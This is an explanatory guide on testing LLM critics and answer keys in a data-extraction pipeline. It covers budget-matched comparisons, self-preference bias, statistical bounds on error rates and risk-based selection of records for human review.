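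As an intermediate option, researchers can provoke errors by arranging difficult conditions. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes these errors from natural and synthetic ones. A team could, for example, remove a table's headings before extraction, let the extractor make its own mistakes, and give the critic the intact table.

### Comparing the checks at equal cost

Every check should judge the same set of extracted records, so that chance differences between extraction runs don't affect the comparison. Every condition should also have the same budget, or a critic may look useful only because its pipeline had a larger budget.

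| Condition | How it spends the extra budget |
|---|---|
| No critic | Longer reasoning or a second attempt by the extractor |
| Same-model critic | One check in a fresh context |
| Cross-model critic | The same prompt and evidence, with a model from another developer |
| Code checks | Writing and running the tests, then repeating failed extractions |

The no-critic and code-check conditions produce new records, so people have to label those too. For each condition, the team reports precision, recall, the catch rate for each kind of error, and the share of correct records lost.

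In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) save all verdicts and costs before joining them to the correct answers, so nobody can adjust a decision rule to fit the answers. They also count failed and unreadable calls against the budget.

The study then compares two ways of using about 5,120 calls. Checking 5,120 items once gave a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, while checking 1,024 items five times gave 63.8%, but the higher accuracy covers only a fifth of the items. If 10% of the items are wrong and a single check catches 40% of them, checking everything once removes about 205 errors. Even a perfect check of 1,024 items would remove only about 102. Much of the study uses simulated errors, so its design is more informative than its accuracy figures.

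It takes many errors to establish a small difference between critics. Suppose one critic catches 60 of 100 planted errors and another catches 70. If the first catches 12 errors that the second misses, and the second catches 22 that the first misses, two equally good critics would show a gap at least this large about 12% of the time.

### Testing whether a critic favours its own model's errors

This test needs wrong records that several extractors produced naturally, since planted errors don't come from any of the extractors. Every critic judges all of these records in a fresh context that doesn't show which model wrote each one. The table shows invented acceptance rates for three models, A, B and C.

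| Critic | A's wrong records | B's wrong records | C's wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 65% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 35% |

Critic C favours its own model's errors by 15 points, even though it accepts 35% of them and an average of 35% of the other models' errors. Critics A and B accept an average of 35% of the errors from C's model, compared with an average of 50% of the errors from each other's models. If C had no bias, it should also accept 15 points fewer of its own model's errors than of the others', but it accepts the same share of both.

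Jin and colleagues used this design to get their odds ratios of 2.32 to 8.53. Their statistical model also allowed for some questions being harder for particular critics. The team should include correct records too, because a critic may favour all output from its own model.

Two models are too few for this test. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) had two models judge the same faulty programs, some written by each, and found no clear sign that either judged its own less well. The paper notes that such a comparison can't separate familiarity with one's own work from other reasons a judge might do better on one set of errors than the other. With more models, the team can see whether the cells where a model judges its own work stand out consistently.

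A builder who only wants to choose a critic for extractor A can skip this analysis and compare the critics on A's wrong records. In the example, critic C is best because it accepts only 30% of them.

### How many clean records are enough

Suppose people check n randomly chosen accepted records and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact formula for such a bound:

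p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 records, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Records checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three hundred clean records therefore support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. Ten clean records are weak evidence of a low error rate, because ten records drawn from a dataset with a 10% error rate would all be clean 35% of the time. Even if all 14 tungsten values that Elhuyar kept in its pilot are correct, they only support a claim that the error rate is below 19%.

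A good dataset can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will be free of errors only 22% of the time. One wrong record raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 475 records to support the same claim. The team should choose the sample size in advance, because sampling until the result looks good gives a bound that is too low.

The bound also assumes that the records are independent, but records from one paper often share a mistake. The formula for a panel's effective number of votes corrects for this too, and Xin applied it to repeated answers in the same way. If 300 records come from 30 papers, ten from each, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, each paper's records count as only 2.7 independent ones. The whole sample then counts as about 81, and the bound rises to 3.7%. The correlation can't be estimated from a sample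 with no errors, so it is safer to take one record per paper.

The people who check the records can miss errors too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of treatments, advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harms was before relying on a report of no harms. If checkers notice only half of the wrong records, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%. Planting a few errors in the sample would show how many the checkers miss.

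The same arithmetic applies to papers the filter rejected, but the rejected pile is usually large. In the earlier example of 10,000 papers, the filter rejected 8,870, including 50 relevant ones. A sample of 300 rejected papers would contain none of the 50 about 18% of the time. If the team found none, the upper bound of 1% would still allow for 88 missed papers, so the team could say only that the filter's recall was probably above 91%.

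### Answer keys with the pipeline's own errors

Using a language model to write the answer key is cheap, but the model may repeat the extractor's mistakes. Suppose the extractor gets 100 of 1,000 records wrong, and the key repeats 60 of these errors but is otherwise correct. The extractor then appears to be 96% accurate instead of 90%.

Scoring critics against the key also ranks them wrongly. A perfect critic rejects all 100 wrong records, but 60 of these count as false rejections because the key lists those records as correct. A critic that makes the same 60 errors as the key and catches only the other 40 gets a perfect score.

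Statistical guarantees also depend on the answer key. Zhang describes a database-query system that was designed to keep its error rate at or below 10% by declining to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold. Its designers set that threshold using automatic labels. The error rate was 17% to 20% when measured against labels from experts who worked blind.

Human answer keys aren't always reliable either. Zhang cites a review in which experts found labelling errors in more than half of the items they examined in two database benchmarks, and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the systems.

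A team that can't have people write the whole answer key can have an expert check part of a model-made one. Jin and colleagues used a model to decide whether each answer matched the dataset's reference answer. A blinded expert agreed with the model on 98 of 100 answers, which puts its error rate below about 6%. That test covers only the matching step, because the expert used the same reference answers. To find errors in the reference answers, the expert has to work from the source without seeing the key.

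Agreement between agents can't replace an answer key, because two critics that each accept 95% of records at random will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

### Estimating risk from the agents' messages

People can usually review only a small share of a dataset, so it helps to know which records are most likely to be wrong. IE-Prop, a method that Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, developed, estimates this from a finished run's trace, the record of what each agent wrote. REPA looks for the agent where a fault began, while IE-Prop estimates the chance that each agent's output is wrong. It has four steps:

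1. A small network turns a sign of the agent's uncertainty, such as its stated confidence, into a starting risk.
2. For each message that the agent received, a second network reads the exchange and predicts two effects on the risk. One applies if the sender was right, the other if the sender was wrong.
3. IE-Prop weights the two effects by the sender's own estimated risk and adds them to the starting risk.
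4. It repeats this for every agent, from the first to the last.

For an agent with one sender, the formula is

log-odds of error = b + (1 − r)d₀ + r·d₁,

where b is the starting risk in log-odds, r is the sender's risk, and d₀ and d₁ are the effects of a right and a wrong sender. Suppose an agent starts with a risk of 20%, d₀ is −0.5 and d₁ is 1.5. Its risk becomes 22% if the sender's risk is 30%, and 43% if the sender's risk is 80%. If the exchange suggests that the agent corrected the sender, d₁ can be negative.

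Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered mathematical, medical and general-knowledge questions. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were arranged in a chain, a fully connected group or a hierarchy. IE-Prop's score is the probability that it ranks a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher on average than a method that used only the final agent's output and task. In chains, which most resemble an extraction pipeline, the average gain on mathematical and medical questions was only 0.015 to 0.030, depending on the model's size. Tracking risk over several steps, instead of using only the previous agent's own uncertainty, raised the average score in chains from 0.631 to 0.655.

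That gain would make little difference to a reviewer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are wrong and a person can review 200. A random 200 would include about 20 of the wrong ones. If the risk estimates for right and wrong records follow bell curves of equal width, the riskiest 200 would include about 34 at a score of 0.631 and about three more at 0.655.

IE-Prop also needs a labelled set of runs for training, and it didn't transfer well. Ganguly and colleagues trained it on two sets of questions and tested it on the third. In only one of nine comparisons did it clearly beat an older method that needs no training, and it clearly lost in another. For two of the question sets, the model that had produced the run also extracted each agent's answer before code compared it with the answer key. The model didn't judge whether the answer was correct, so any contamination is probably mild.

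### Choosing what people review

Simpler signals may work as well. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) estimates the risk that a model's answer is wrong from a second model's reaction to it, without labels. With Mistral-7B as the second model, the paper's better signal scored 0.88 on answers by OLMo-7B, a much less accurate model, against 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. On answers by Qwen-7B, which was nearly as accurate as Mistral, Qwen's own uncertainty worked better. A team can compare such signals on its labelled sample before relying on one.

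Reviewers need to consider how much an error would matter as well as how risky a record is, since an error in a value that decides a dose matters more than one in a rarely used field. Risk scores for records also can't help reviewers find omissions or wrongly rejected papers, so reviewers need to set aside time for those.

Some of the records for review should still be chosen at random. A team that reviews only high-risk records can't learn how many low-risk records contain errors, so it can't estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. If people can review 500 records, they could take the 200 with the highest risk scores and 300 at random from the rest. They would correct the errors among the 200, and if the 300 had no errors, the team could report an error rate below 1% for the records outside the top 200.
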